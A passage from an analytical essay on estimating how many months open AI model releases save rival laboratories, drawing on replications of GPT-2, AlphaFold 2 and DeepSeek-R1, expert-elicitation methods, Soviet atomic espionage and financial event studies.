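Stronger teams may have needed less time. In August 2019 OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet published a full-sized model. By then NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. We know only that each of the unnamed groups finished some time between February and August. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far the replication efforts had got, since researchers often keep results private until the paper comes out.

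### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In late 2020 it far outperformed its competitors at CASP14, a blind test held every two years. DeepMind outlined its approach at the conference but didn't publish the method. The runner-up, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, set out to build a similar system.

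In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021), Baek, DiMaio and colleagues list five ideas that DeepMind had disclosed. For example, AlphaFold 2 worked directly from alignments of related protein sequences, while earlier systems had used statistics computed from those alignments. It also refined the positions of the atoms instead of only the distances between them. Baker's team tried many ways of combining the five ideas and added one of its own, a third processing stream for three-dimensional coordinates. Its system, RoseTTAFold, was running on a public testing service by 15 May 2021, about five months after CASP14. The paper came out on 15 July.

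RoseTTAFold beat every system from CASP14 except AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI, reading the values off a chart, puts RoseTTAFold's average score for structural similarity at 80.3 out of 100, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. The number of months saved therefore depends on the score a biologist needs. AlphaFold 2's weights would have saved about five months for a biologist who could work with a score of 80, and more than seven for one who needed 90. We can't tell how many more, because DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, so nobody could then observe how long others would have taken to reach 90 without it.

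Limited computing power, as well as missing knowledge, may explain part of the ten-point gap. Baek and colleagues suggest that their hardware limited the size of the models they could try. They also point out that DeepMind used several processors for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold's network needed about ten minutes on one processor. If DeepMind had published its weights, the laboratory would not have had to train a large model, but it would still have needed enough computing power to run such long predictions.

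### Reasoning models after o1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It sold access to the model but kept the weights and the training method private. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, which had comparable performance. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as much.

DeepSeek had more to work with than the knowledge that a reasoning model was possible. It had already introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, in early 2024, before o1 came out. If OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek is right, distillation helped as well. Epoch AI's author mentions an even shorter wait in a footnote, having heard that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. This is hearsay, and it doesn't show how good the result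 was.

R1 was far more open than o1. DeepSeek published its weights and an outline of its training method, but withheld the training data and many settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the attempts to replicate R1. Many teams had R1 solve mathematics and coding problems and then trained smaller models on its written reasoning, as DeepSeek had done for its own distilled models. On the 2024 AIME problems, the AM project scored 72.7 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter model and Light-R1 scored 73.0, about level with the 72.6 of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model.

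These teams matched the small models within about three months by using R1 rather than rebuilding it. Teams that learned only from R1's published method did less well. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reports that the best open attempt at training without examples from a stronger model scored 43.3 per cent on the same problems with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek's distilled model of that size scored 55.5. The 12-point difference is a rough measure of what the weights added to the published method. It is rough because the set has only 30 problems, so the difference is fewer than four problems, and because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

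A model can also appear to catch up earlier than it really does if its training data included the test questions. Light-R1's developers found problems from MATH-500, a common test, in several of the public training sets. Zhang and colleagues found only two projects whose reports mentioned removing such overlaps properly.

Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) argues that one of R1's main effects was psychological, as companies stopped asking "can we do this?" and started asking how to do it well. But OpenAI's o1 had shown four months earlier that reasoning models were possible. If Hugging Face is right, a rival learns more from an announcement when it comes from a developer with similar resources, since a company with few chips can't assume that it could repeat what OpenAI did. Hugging Face benefits when open models do well, and it gives no dates that could be used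 to measure this effect.

| Result | What others could use | What the developer withheld | Follower | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper, smaller models, tokenizer | Largest weights, training code, data | OpenGPT-2 | 6 |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | Outline of five ideas | Full method, code, weights | RoseTTAFold, less accurate | 5 to 7 |
| o1, September 2024 | Paid access | Weights, training method | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
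| R1's distilled models, January 2025 | R1's weights, outline of the method | Training data and settings | AM and Light-R1 | about 3 at most |

The waits in the table, four to seven months for the closed results and about three for R1, are hard to compare because the followers had different goals. DeepSeek was building a leading model from scratch, while the teams that followed R1 were fine-tuning small models that other companies had already trained. The cases are also famous partly because somebody matched them quickly. A fair data set would include the announcements that nobody matched, and the survival calculation is meant to account for those.

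### When the rival was already working on it

If a rival reproduces a result soon after its release, the result may have been easy to copy, or the rival may have been about to reach it anyway. Historians of science call the second case simultaneous discovery. Whether simultaneous discovery matters depends on what the analyst is estimating.

Two hypothetical rivals both match a closed model four months after its announcement. One had been working on the same idea for a year and would have finished then anyway. The other started on the day of the announcement and would otherwise have started a year later. Publishing the weights with the announcement would have saved each of them four months, but the announcement saved the first rival nothing and the second a year. Simultaneous discovery therefore doesn't distort the estimate for the weights, but it makes the four-month wait almost useless for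 estimating how much time the announcement saved. It also makes it risky to assume that releasing the weights would save four months for a new result that no rival is working on.

Earlier work can help tell the two cases apart. DeepSeek's GRPO paper and the Baker laboratory's second place at CASP14 show that both teams were already close. Copying also takes at least as long as training a model. RoseTTAFold's training took four weeks, so a team that had begun after CASP14 could have finished by May. If a follower fully matched a release in less time than the training run takes, that would be strong evidence that it had started before the release.

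Publication dates add another error. Suppose the leader finishes a model three months before announcing it, and the rival publishes its match four months after the announcement, having finished it two months earlier. The public dates show a gap of four months, but the rival actually finished five months after the leader. Releasing the weights on announcement day would have saved the rival only two months, because it was already two months from finishing. RoseTTAFold was on the testing service two months before its paper appeared, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so delays of this size are realistic.

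The choice of what to release is harder to correct for. A developer gives up less by publishing a model that others are about to match. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that keeping GPT-2 secret was no longer a workable strategy, because motivated actors could replicate it even if OpenAI never released it. Their other reasons for publishing included how little misuse they had found. Still, a public copy already existed when the full model came out. A data set could record GPT-2 as a closed result with a wait of six months, or as an open result that a rival had matched almost three months before its release.

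If developers often decide this way, rivals will match open results quickly even when openness doesn't help them. In the invented data, the median wait was 5 months for open results and 10 for closed ones, a difference of 5 months. If rivals would have matched those open results in 7 months without the published details, publication saved only 2 months. The analyst needs to compare open results with closed results that rivals were equally close to matching.

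### Citations and their control groups

Economists who study patents have long faced a similar problem. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) studied whether inventors learn more from nearby inventions than from distant ones. Counting how often patents cite others from the same city isn't enough, because if most of an industry is in one city, its patents will often cite each other even when knowledge travels freely.

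Jaffe and colleagues paired each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same period and field that didn't cite the original. They then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the original. The controls give the number of matches expected from the industry's location alone, and any excess suggests that knowledge passed locally. The citing patents came from the same country, state and metropolitan area more often than the controls did, and this local advantage faded only very slowly. *Localized Knowledge Spillovers* applies the design to clusters of research laboratories in the north-eastern United States, where citations came from the original's own cluster four to six times as often as expected from the controls.

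The result depends on how closely the controls resemble the citing patents. If the controls are too different, ordinary similarity between patents in the same narrow field looks like learning. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, which covers patents from 1976 to 2015, therefore uses several measures of technological similarity, following a 2005 paper by Thompson and Fox-Kean.

The design could be adapted to a Chinese laboratory's use of a Western open model. Suppose that 60 per cent of Chinese models whose papers cite Llama share one of its design features, and that 45 per cent of similar models from the same months share it without citing Llama. Only the excess of 15 percentage points suggests borrowing, since the rest would probably have chosen the feature anyway. To estimate time saved, the analyst would also have to compare when the two groups reached the same capability. If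 the citing laboratories got there two months earlier, Llama might have helped them, or they might be better laboratories that also read, and so cite, more papers.

Citation dates are a poor measure of the months an open AI release saves a rival. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures diffusion in the United States by the most common delay between a publication and the work that cites it. Between firms, this delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Part of the variation between industries came from delays in publishing. The most common delay shows when a field as a whole took up an idea, but the months saved depend on when the first strong rival used it, which may have been years earlier.

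Edwin Mansfield's 1985 survey of 100 American firms measured leaks more directly. Rivals generally learned within about 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something new, and within about a year how a new product or process worked in detail. If the details would leak in a year anyway, publishing them immediately saves rivals about a year at most. This is a useful upper limit for a published method but not for published weights, which also save the rival a training run.

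The survey is four decades old, and AI researchers share results much faster than manufacturers did then. A leak in AI may take only weeks, which would lower the ceiling.

Citations also record what a team acknowledged, which may differ from what it needed. According to Hugging Face, developers repeatedly used R1 as a reference point when releasing new models in the following year. A paper that cites R1 only to compare scores would count as a sign of influence even if its developers had borrowed nothing. Laboratories that publish no papers leave no citations, however much they copy. Since Chinese laboratories publish more about their leading models than American ones do, a citation count would tend to show knowledge flowing to China and miss much of what flows back. Whether a team could have managed without the work it cites is a question for its members or for others who have built similar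 systems.

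## What can expert judgement supply, and has it been right before?

People who have trained large models know roughly how long data cleaning takes and how often runs fail, so they can estimate when a rival would have succeeded without the release. Published estimates often rely on such judgements, and one for GPT-3 relies on a single researcher's remark. In expert elicitation, a more careful procedure, an analyst collects experts' estimates, asks how uncertain they are, and checks whether each expert's stated uncertainty is credible.

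### Asking the question

The question has to specify the release, the rival, the capability, the required reliability and the other ways the rival could have gained the capability, so that all the experts answer the same question. It could read: "Suppose developer D had published neither the weights nor the technical report of model M, and every other release, sale and leak had happened as it did. On what date would laboratory L first have had a model that solves at least 60 per cent of problem set X, with one attempt at each problem?" The organiser then subtracts the date on which L actually reached that score from the experts' estimate to get the number of months saved.

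Each expert gives three dates. The low one should have a 5 per cent chance of being too late, the middle one an even chance of being too early or too late, and the high one a 5 per cent chance of being too early. Two experts who both say "five months" disagree a great deal if one means four to six and the other means zero to twenty.

Group discussion brings out useful facts, but people tend to defer to whoever is senior or speaks first. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, deals with this by keeping answers anonymous. Experts answer privately, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also has two private rounds but puts a discussion between them. In the discussion, one expert might mention that L had already started a training run before the release. Another might realise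 she had misread "first have" as "first publish". The experts then revise their answers in private, and the facilitator combines them with a formula instead of pressing the group to agree.

### Weighting the experts

The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to weight them equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed weighting experts by how well they do on test questions from the same field. The test questions need answers that the organiser knows and the experts don't. The gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 would be a poor test question because experts in the field remember it. Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's research compute would have been a good one before it was published.

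Cooke scores two things. The first is calibration. If an expert's three values mean what they should, 5 per cent of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45 per cent between the low and the middle, 45 per cent between the middle and the high, and 5 per cent above the high. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the shares that actually occurred sᵢ. The mismatch is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

With N test questions, 2ND roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Cooke's calibration score is the probability, under this distribution, that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

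The second score, information, is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. It is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), averaged over the questions, where rᵢ is the fraction of the plausible range that lies in the i-th of the expert's four intervals. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and is zero if calibration is below a cut-off, here 0.05.

In this invented example, three experts answer ten test questions and then the question about laboratory L. The second column shows how many true answers fell below the low value, between the low and middle values, between the middle and high values, and above the high value.

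| Expert | Test results | Calibration | Information | Weight | Months saved (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1, 3, 8 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0 | 9, 12, 15 |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 2, 5, 14 |

The organiser combines the answers by averaging the probabilities that the experts give to each possible saving. Straight lines drawn between each expert's three values supply these probabilities. A gives an 86 per cent chance that the release saved less than 7 months, B gives 4 per cent and C gives 60. These average 50 per cent, so the combined middle estimate with equal weights is 7 months. With performance weights it is 4 months, and the chance of a smaller saving than that is 59 per cent for A and 35 for C.

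B accounts for the whole difference. B's ranges were too narrow, as six of the ten test answers fell outside them when only one should have. The weights have less effect on the uncertainty. The combined 90 per cent range is 1 to 15 months with equal weights and 1 to 13 months with performance weights.

B could still be right. B might be an engineer who used to work at L and knows exactly what the laboratory lacked, but is bad at expressing doubt as percentages. Ten questions are also few, and statisticians disagree about how much performance weights improve on a plain average. A bigger problem is that the counterfactual question, unlike the test questions, has no known answer, so an expert who is good at estimating how long things took may be no better than others at estimating how long they would have taken without the release.

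### What officials and executives say about the gap

On 5 May 2026, Dario Amodei told the audience at an Anthropic event for financial companies that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind his own. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*, he concluded that firms had about that long to repair their software before Chinese models matched Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that he hedged the estimate with "would guess" and "maybe", and that he put other American laboratories one to three months behind. Three weeks earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had put the American lead over China at three to six months, according to The Edge Singapore. David Sacks put it at six to nine months.

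None of them said how sure he was, and the implied chance of a much shorter lag depends on that. Suppose Amodei's uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on nine months. If he was 90 per cent sure of his range, the curve implies about a one in 2,000 chance that the lag was under three months. If he only thought the range more likely than not, the chance was about one in eleven.

He also named no test, so it is hard to say whether he was right. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* set his remark beside the release, ten weeks later, of Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But Axios also reported that Amodei was talking about dangerous cyber capabilities, and tests by the British and American institutes found K3's hacking skills well below the frontier. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by 8 months overall falls inside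 his range, while AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag on cyber tasks mostly falls below it.

Both men had an interest in the answer. Amodei was addressing his own company's customers, who have more reason to buy security tools if the threat is close. Bessent was dismissing a suggestion that China was catching up quickly. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Amodei and his company of an "unfounded confidence" in opinions about China that is closer to religious faith than to analysis.

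Even if these remarks were impartial and precise, they would give only the lag, and neither man said what it would have been without open releases.

### What forecasting panels have asked

Forecasting panels avoid some of these problems because they put precisely worded questions to many people and can score the answers later. The largest regular effort on AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. LEAP's fourth wave covered AI's effect on AI research, company valuations, hiring and data-centre construction. Its eighth, which the institute published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covered AI's overall impact, the arrival of artificial general intelligence and the length of tasks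 that models can complete. The institute didn't list the gap between American and Chinese models among the main topics of either wave.

Others have made predictions about the gap, though not as panels. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. That prediction can be checked, but it doesn't estimate the gap in months. Doubleword forecast that open models would draw level on 3 December 2026, and that turned out wrong.

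Nobody seems to have asked a panel the counterfactual question. LEAP does ask conditional questions, such as when artificial general intelligence will arrive if it arrives before 2100, and those forecasts can be scored if the condition comes true. Before a release, an organiser could ask when L will reach 60 per cent if D publishes M's weights in June, and when it will if D doesn't. One of the two forecasts could eventually be scored. The difference between them still wouldn't be a clean estimate of the months saved, because developers are more willing to publish a model that others are about to match, as OpenAI was with GPT-2. A forecaster who knows this will give an earlier date for L if D publishes, even if the weights are useless to L.

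A question's wording can also make a panel's answers misleading. One LEAP question asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each of several scenarios for AI progress. A panellist who expects 30 per cent to choose the slow scenario would answer "30 per cent" whether nearly certain or very unsure of that figure, so the answer is not the probability of slow progress.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. An expert who makes that mistake will tend to overestimate months saved, because T(with) has already happened and the expert puts T(without) too late. In the compute model, a release worth a threefold gain saves 4.9 months if the rival's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. An expert who thinks progress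 is half as fast on a log scale would estimate 9.7 months.

The organiser of an elicitation could correct for this with test questions about the pace of AI, and many are available. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a forecasting survey whose questions could all be scored within the year. About half concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest concerned AI's real-world effects.

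### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is a case, with archives now open, in which experts made forecasts about a rival that had benefited from a leak. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American project, tested its own on 29 August 1949. In the four years between, American officials and scientists tried to predict when the Soviet test would come. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects their forecasts.

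| Forecaster | When | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the American project | September to November 1945 | from 1950 to 1965, in three statements |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | about 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
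| CIA | September 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Only Vandenberg guessed too early, and within six months he had moved to "not more than five years". Groves had access to more secrets than anyone and made some of the worst forecasts. Gordin finds that, in general, people with more secret information expected the Soviets to take longer and were further from the truth. Groves knew that the Americans had cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium and that the Soviet economy was in ruins, but he didn't account for how much Stalin would sacrifice to get a bomb. The physicists thought mainly about the physics, which was the easier part, and came closer partly because they overlooked the shortages that Groves worried about.

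This is a good argument for test questions, since an organiser who chose experts by their access to information would have given Groves the most weight. It also shows how agreement can mislead. Many forecasters said "five years", but they rarely said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and some kept saying "five years" as the years passed. According to Steury's *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA's range dated back to 1946, when the analysts had little evidence, and was almost unchanged at the time of the Soviet test.

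The forecasts can be read as estimates of T(without), because the Soviet spies were a secret and, according to Gordin, none of the forecasters explicitly allowed for them. Bethe and Seitz expected a bomb in about 1951, which implies that the spies saved around two years. The CIA's forecast implies almost four years, and Groves's last one implies 11 to 16. But these figures also include the effects of everything else the forecasters got wrong, such as Stalin's willingness to put hundreds of thousands of people to work on the project.

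Something like this may have happened to William Laurence, the *New York Times* science writer. In November 1948 he wrote that America had about four years left before the Soviet Union got the bomb, which points to late 1952. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. After the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying, Laurence wrote that Fuchs had brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least three years and possibly ten. The low end of that estimate implies that the Soviets would have had the bomb in August 1952 without Fuchs, which is close to Laurence's original forecast. He may have been attributing his own forecasting error to Fuchs.

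### How much time did the spies save?

The first official estimate came in April 1951 from the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the American nuclear programme. In *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, they concluded that Fuchs (who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory), Bruno Pontecorvo, Allan Nunn May and David Greenglass had together advanced the Soviet programme by "18 months as a minimum".

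The staff had no Soviet records, so they reasoned from the American project. The Americans had built three plants for separating uranium-235, each using a different process, and one process proved far better than the others. With Fuchs's help, the Soviets could go straight to that one. The staff argued that if the United States had known early in the war what the spies had told Moscow by the end of 1945, its own project would probably be at least 18 months further along.

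This mirror-image argument assumes that the same thing held up both countries. Much of the American delay came from ignorance, because nobody had built a bomb before. If the Soviets were mainly short of materials, the same information would have saved them less time. The estimate is also of the time saved in reaching the programme's general level, which may differ from the time saved on the first bomb. And it counts Pontecorvo, although the staff admitted that he might not have passed on any secrets before he fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950. If he hadn't, he contributed nothing to the first bomb, which the Soviets had tested a year earlier.

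Later writers have credited different people with different amounts.

| Estimate | Who gets the credit | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs's former Los Alamos colleagues, as Laurence reported | Fuchs | at least 1 year |
| Joint Committee staff, 1951 | four men | at least 18 months |
| Laurence | Fuchs | 3 to 10 years |
| Federation of American Scientists, 1994 | Fuchs, May and other Western scientists | about 2 years, "according to some estimates" |
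| Carnegie Corporation (1995), on David Holloway's research | all stolen secrets | "months or even years" |
| History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, citing a recent estimate | Fuchs | 6 months to 2 years |
| A biography of Melita Norwood | Norwood | 5 years |

The last figure is an outlier. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* reports that the biographer was a friend of Norwood's and that the book was controversial. If the figure were right, the Soviets would have needed until 1954 without her, even with everything Fuchs gave them. Most of the other figures fall between one and two years, but they aren't independent, because later writers had read the earlier ones.

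### What the archives settled

In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information had produced the Soviet bomb. According to History Today, the scientists were incensed and published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. A Russian history journal printed many of the documents in *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project* (Visgin, 1992). Holloway, a Stanford historian who wrote the standard account of the project, has used these and later releases. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he said the new material would change some details of his story but not its outline.

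The records show that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which Fuchs had described in detail. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, chose that design because they were under pressure to be quick. Fuchs also passed on a fact about plutonium that ruled out the simplest kind of bomb, before the Soviets had any samples to measure.

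The Soviets were slow to use the information they had, though. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it for most of a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the report was a trap. Even later, the physicist Rudolf Peierls noted in The New York Review of Books in 1995, Khariton's team had to check Fuchs's description themselves in case it was wrong. A laboratory can test downloaded model weights in an afternoon, so the Soviet delays are a poor guide to how fast a rival can use an open release.

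The archives also show that a shortage of uranium delayed the project, which the 1951 estimate had missed. In August 1945 the Soviets didn't know where they would get enough, and they found the large deposits in eastern Germany only in 1946. In 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way, about half of them in mining or prospecting. The reactor that made plutonium for the bomb started in June 1948. If the plutonium would have been ready only in 1949 whatever the spies delivered, Fuchs's bomb design saved only as much time as the Soviets would have needed after that to finish their own. His information about separating uranium-235, which had so impressed the committee staff, didn't speed up the first bomb, because Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

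One of the clearest savings in the Soviet bomb project came from captured uranium. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed Los Alamos, gives the same figure in an interview at the National Security Archive, though he seems to be repeating what he had heard. An outside expert who knew about Fuchs's spying but not about the oxide could easily have credited that year to Fuchs.

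### The published report

The Soviets also had a legal source. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released the Smyth Report, an official history of the project that described its methods in general terms. Peierls wrote that Soviet scientists used both secret information and the Smyth Report when choosing between possible approaches.

The Soviets read the Smyth Report closely. The Army's first edition, of about 1,000 copies, included a passage on reactor "poisoning", in which products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut the reactor down. Officials removed a key sentence from that passage before Princeton University Press published the book in September 1945. The historian Alex Wellerstein shows on his blog, Restricted Data, that the 1946 Russian translation claims to follow the Princeton edition but contains the missing sentence word for word, so somebody in Moscow had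 evidently compared the two editions.

The Smyth Report lowers any estimate of the time the spies saved the Soviets, because the Soviets would have had the report anyway. Stalin turned the Soviet project into a crash programme in August 1945, the month the report came out. The committee staff imagined an America that received the spies' information early in the war, before the report was published. Nobody seems to have estimated how many months the report itself saved, although publishing it was closer to an open release than anything Fuchs did.

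### From the copy to the Soviet design

On 24 September 1951 the Soviets tested a second bomb, which they had designed themselves. It yielded 38 kilotons, compared with about 20 for the first. The test date suggests a way to estimate T(without) from events instead of opinions. If 1951 is when Soviet scientists could produce a bomb unaided, copying the American one saved them 25 months.

The estimate of 25 months could be too high or too low. The team had to finish the copy first, and might have completed its own design sooner if it had worked on nothing else. But the second bomb also drew on the test of the first, on reactors that the intelligence had helped to shape and on what the team had learned from Fuchs, and without these it might have come later than 1951.

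The supply of materials may have determined the date here too. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website that is not a strong source, describes a Soviet bomb of 1951 as half the weight of the American model, with a core of plutonium and uranium-235. The Soviets couldn't have built that core before they had enriched uranium, however quickly the designers worked.

Kurchatov's own forecasts are a reason to be cautious about all such estimates. He knew the Soviet project from the inside and had the stolen documents, but he first promised a bomb by 1947, two years too early. That error is about as large as the time the spies saved, according to most of these estimates.

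The archives showed what the Soviets knew, when they knew it and what they lacked, but they couldn't show how a Soviet project would have gone without spies. Holloway still says only that it would have gone "more slowly". Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, thinks the spies helped far more than Soviet scientists would admit, a view he gave after historians identified another spy at Los Alamos, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019). The committee's minimum of 18 months still falls within the recent range of six months to two years, so the estimate has changed little after nearly seventy years of new evidence.

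The hydrogen bomb is a better comparison. In 1948 Fuchs sent Moscow an account of the American ideas for one, and the Soviets set up two groups to study the problem. According to Holloway, the group under Yakov Zeldovich saw Fuchs's material and the group under Igor Tamm didn't. Andrei Sakharov, who was in Tamm's group, proposed a different design, which the Soviets tested in August 1953. The American ideas that Fuchs had passed on were misleading, so they may have slowed Zeldovich's group. However, the groups also had different members, and Zeldovich's people later joined the work on Sakharov's design.

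## Can a comparison be found that the release did not touch?

Tamm's group, which worked without Fuchs's material, is the kind of comparison an analyst of AI releases would want. The equivalent for an open release would be a laboratory that wanted the capability as much as the rival did but could not use the model.

### Why no laboratory is left out

Anyone can download published weights, so an analyst can't be sure that any laboratory was unaffected by the release. A company that ignores the model can still learn from one that uses it. If Alibaba improved a DeepSeek model and explained how in a technical report, a third company could copy the method without downloading the model.

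The leading country uses the released models too. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies also mention them. American patents often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the Chinese models and leave them out of patents for legal and political reasons. If so, an analyst who relied on patents would wrongly count those companies as untreated.

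Some groups use open models more than others, but all of them use them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined 48,129 scientific papers and found that the share using open models rose in every group of authors. Papers with a Chinese institution or a Chinese-named lead author contributed 13.9 percentage points of the rise, and papers with no link to China contributed 9.2.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 only once others could match it, and other developers seem to choose similarly. This makes releases look more helpful than they are. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared 86 language models and found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish a model for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model on MMLU, a knowledge test scored out of 100.

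### Before and after

In an event study, the analyst measures an outcome shortly before and after each of many releases and averages the changes. The effects of unrelated news should then cancel out, unless such news tends to arrive on release dates.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares yields on American government bonds, the interest rates investors earn on them, around 23 open and 24 closed model releases from late 2022 to 2025. The window for each release runs from 15 trading days before it to 15 days after. Compared with its trend, the yield on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, though Björkegren allows for many other explanations. The study measures interest rates, which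 don't show when any laboratory reached a capability.

An analyst of months saved could keep Björkegren's design and replace the bond yield with a rival's lag, but several of his solutions would stop working. With 47 windows of 31 trading days in under three years, the average trading day falls into about two windows. Björkegren adds up the effects of all the releases whose windows cover a given day. That may be a fair approximation for bond yields, but it would be wrong for months saved, because the second of two equally good open models saves a rival much less than the first.

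To see how often chance alone would produce such a pattern, he also repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of placebo dates, trading days picked at random. When he used median changes, the rise around open releases mostly stayed within the range that covered 90 per cent of the random draws. So even with a new price every trading day, he could barely tell the effect of 23 open releases from noise.

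A placebo date for estimating months saved would have to be one with no recent open release. Björkegren's list has an open release about every six weeks, even though it leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent. If a rival takes three months to put a released model to use, almost no date qualifies.

His estimates are causal only if release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves yields. The equivalent assumption seems doubtful for laboratories, because they watch each other. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out. That may have been a coincidence, but a developer that expects a rival's launch has good reason to bring its own forward. Rivals can also react before a release, as bond yields did when they began to drift in the seven trading days beforehand. A laboratory that hears that strong weights are coming may postpone its own training run, which would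 make its progress before the release look slower than normal.

Single events are harder still to interpret. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how share prices moved around R1 and Kimi K3. When Moonshot announced K3, Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, lost 35.1 per cent of its market value in two days and MiniMax lost 17.1 per cent. At the time, companies were reporting earnings, investors were revaluing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga warns that this other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so they aren't even an upper limit on K3's effect.

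Share prices would be a poor guide to months saved even without the other news, because a release can take a rival's customers while saving the rival's engineers months of work. Taboga's window also closed ten days before Moonshot published K3's weights, which let Zhipu download a model stronger than its own.

### Comparing the more exposed with the less exposed

Difference-in-differences compares two groups, one of which the release affected more, and subtracts one group's change from the other's:

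effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (other group after − other group before)

Suppose a laboratory that built on a release goes from 600 to 950 points on CAISI's scale, while one that didn't goes from 700 to 940. The first gained 350 points and the second 240, so the estimated effect of the release is 110 points. The American frontier has recently advanced 54 points a month, so 110 points is about two months of progress.

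The design assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the release (parallel trends) and that nobody reacted to it in advance (no anticipation). *Difference-in-Differences with Unpoolable Data* (2024) states both assumptions formally. A laboratory that builds on other companies' models probably differs from one that doesn't. It may have fewer chips, for instance, and so would have progressed more slowly even without the release. The estimate would then mix the release's effect with the difference in trends, as *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) explains.

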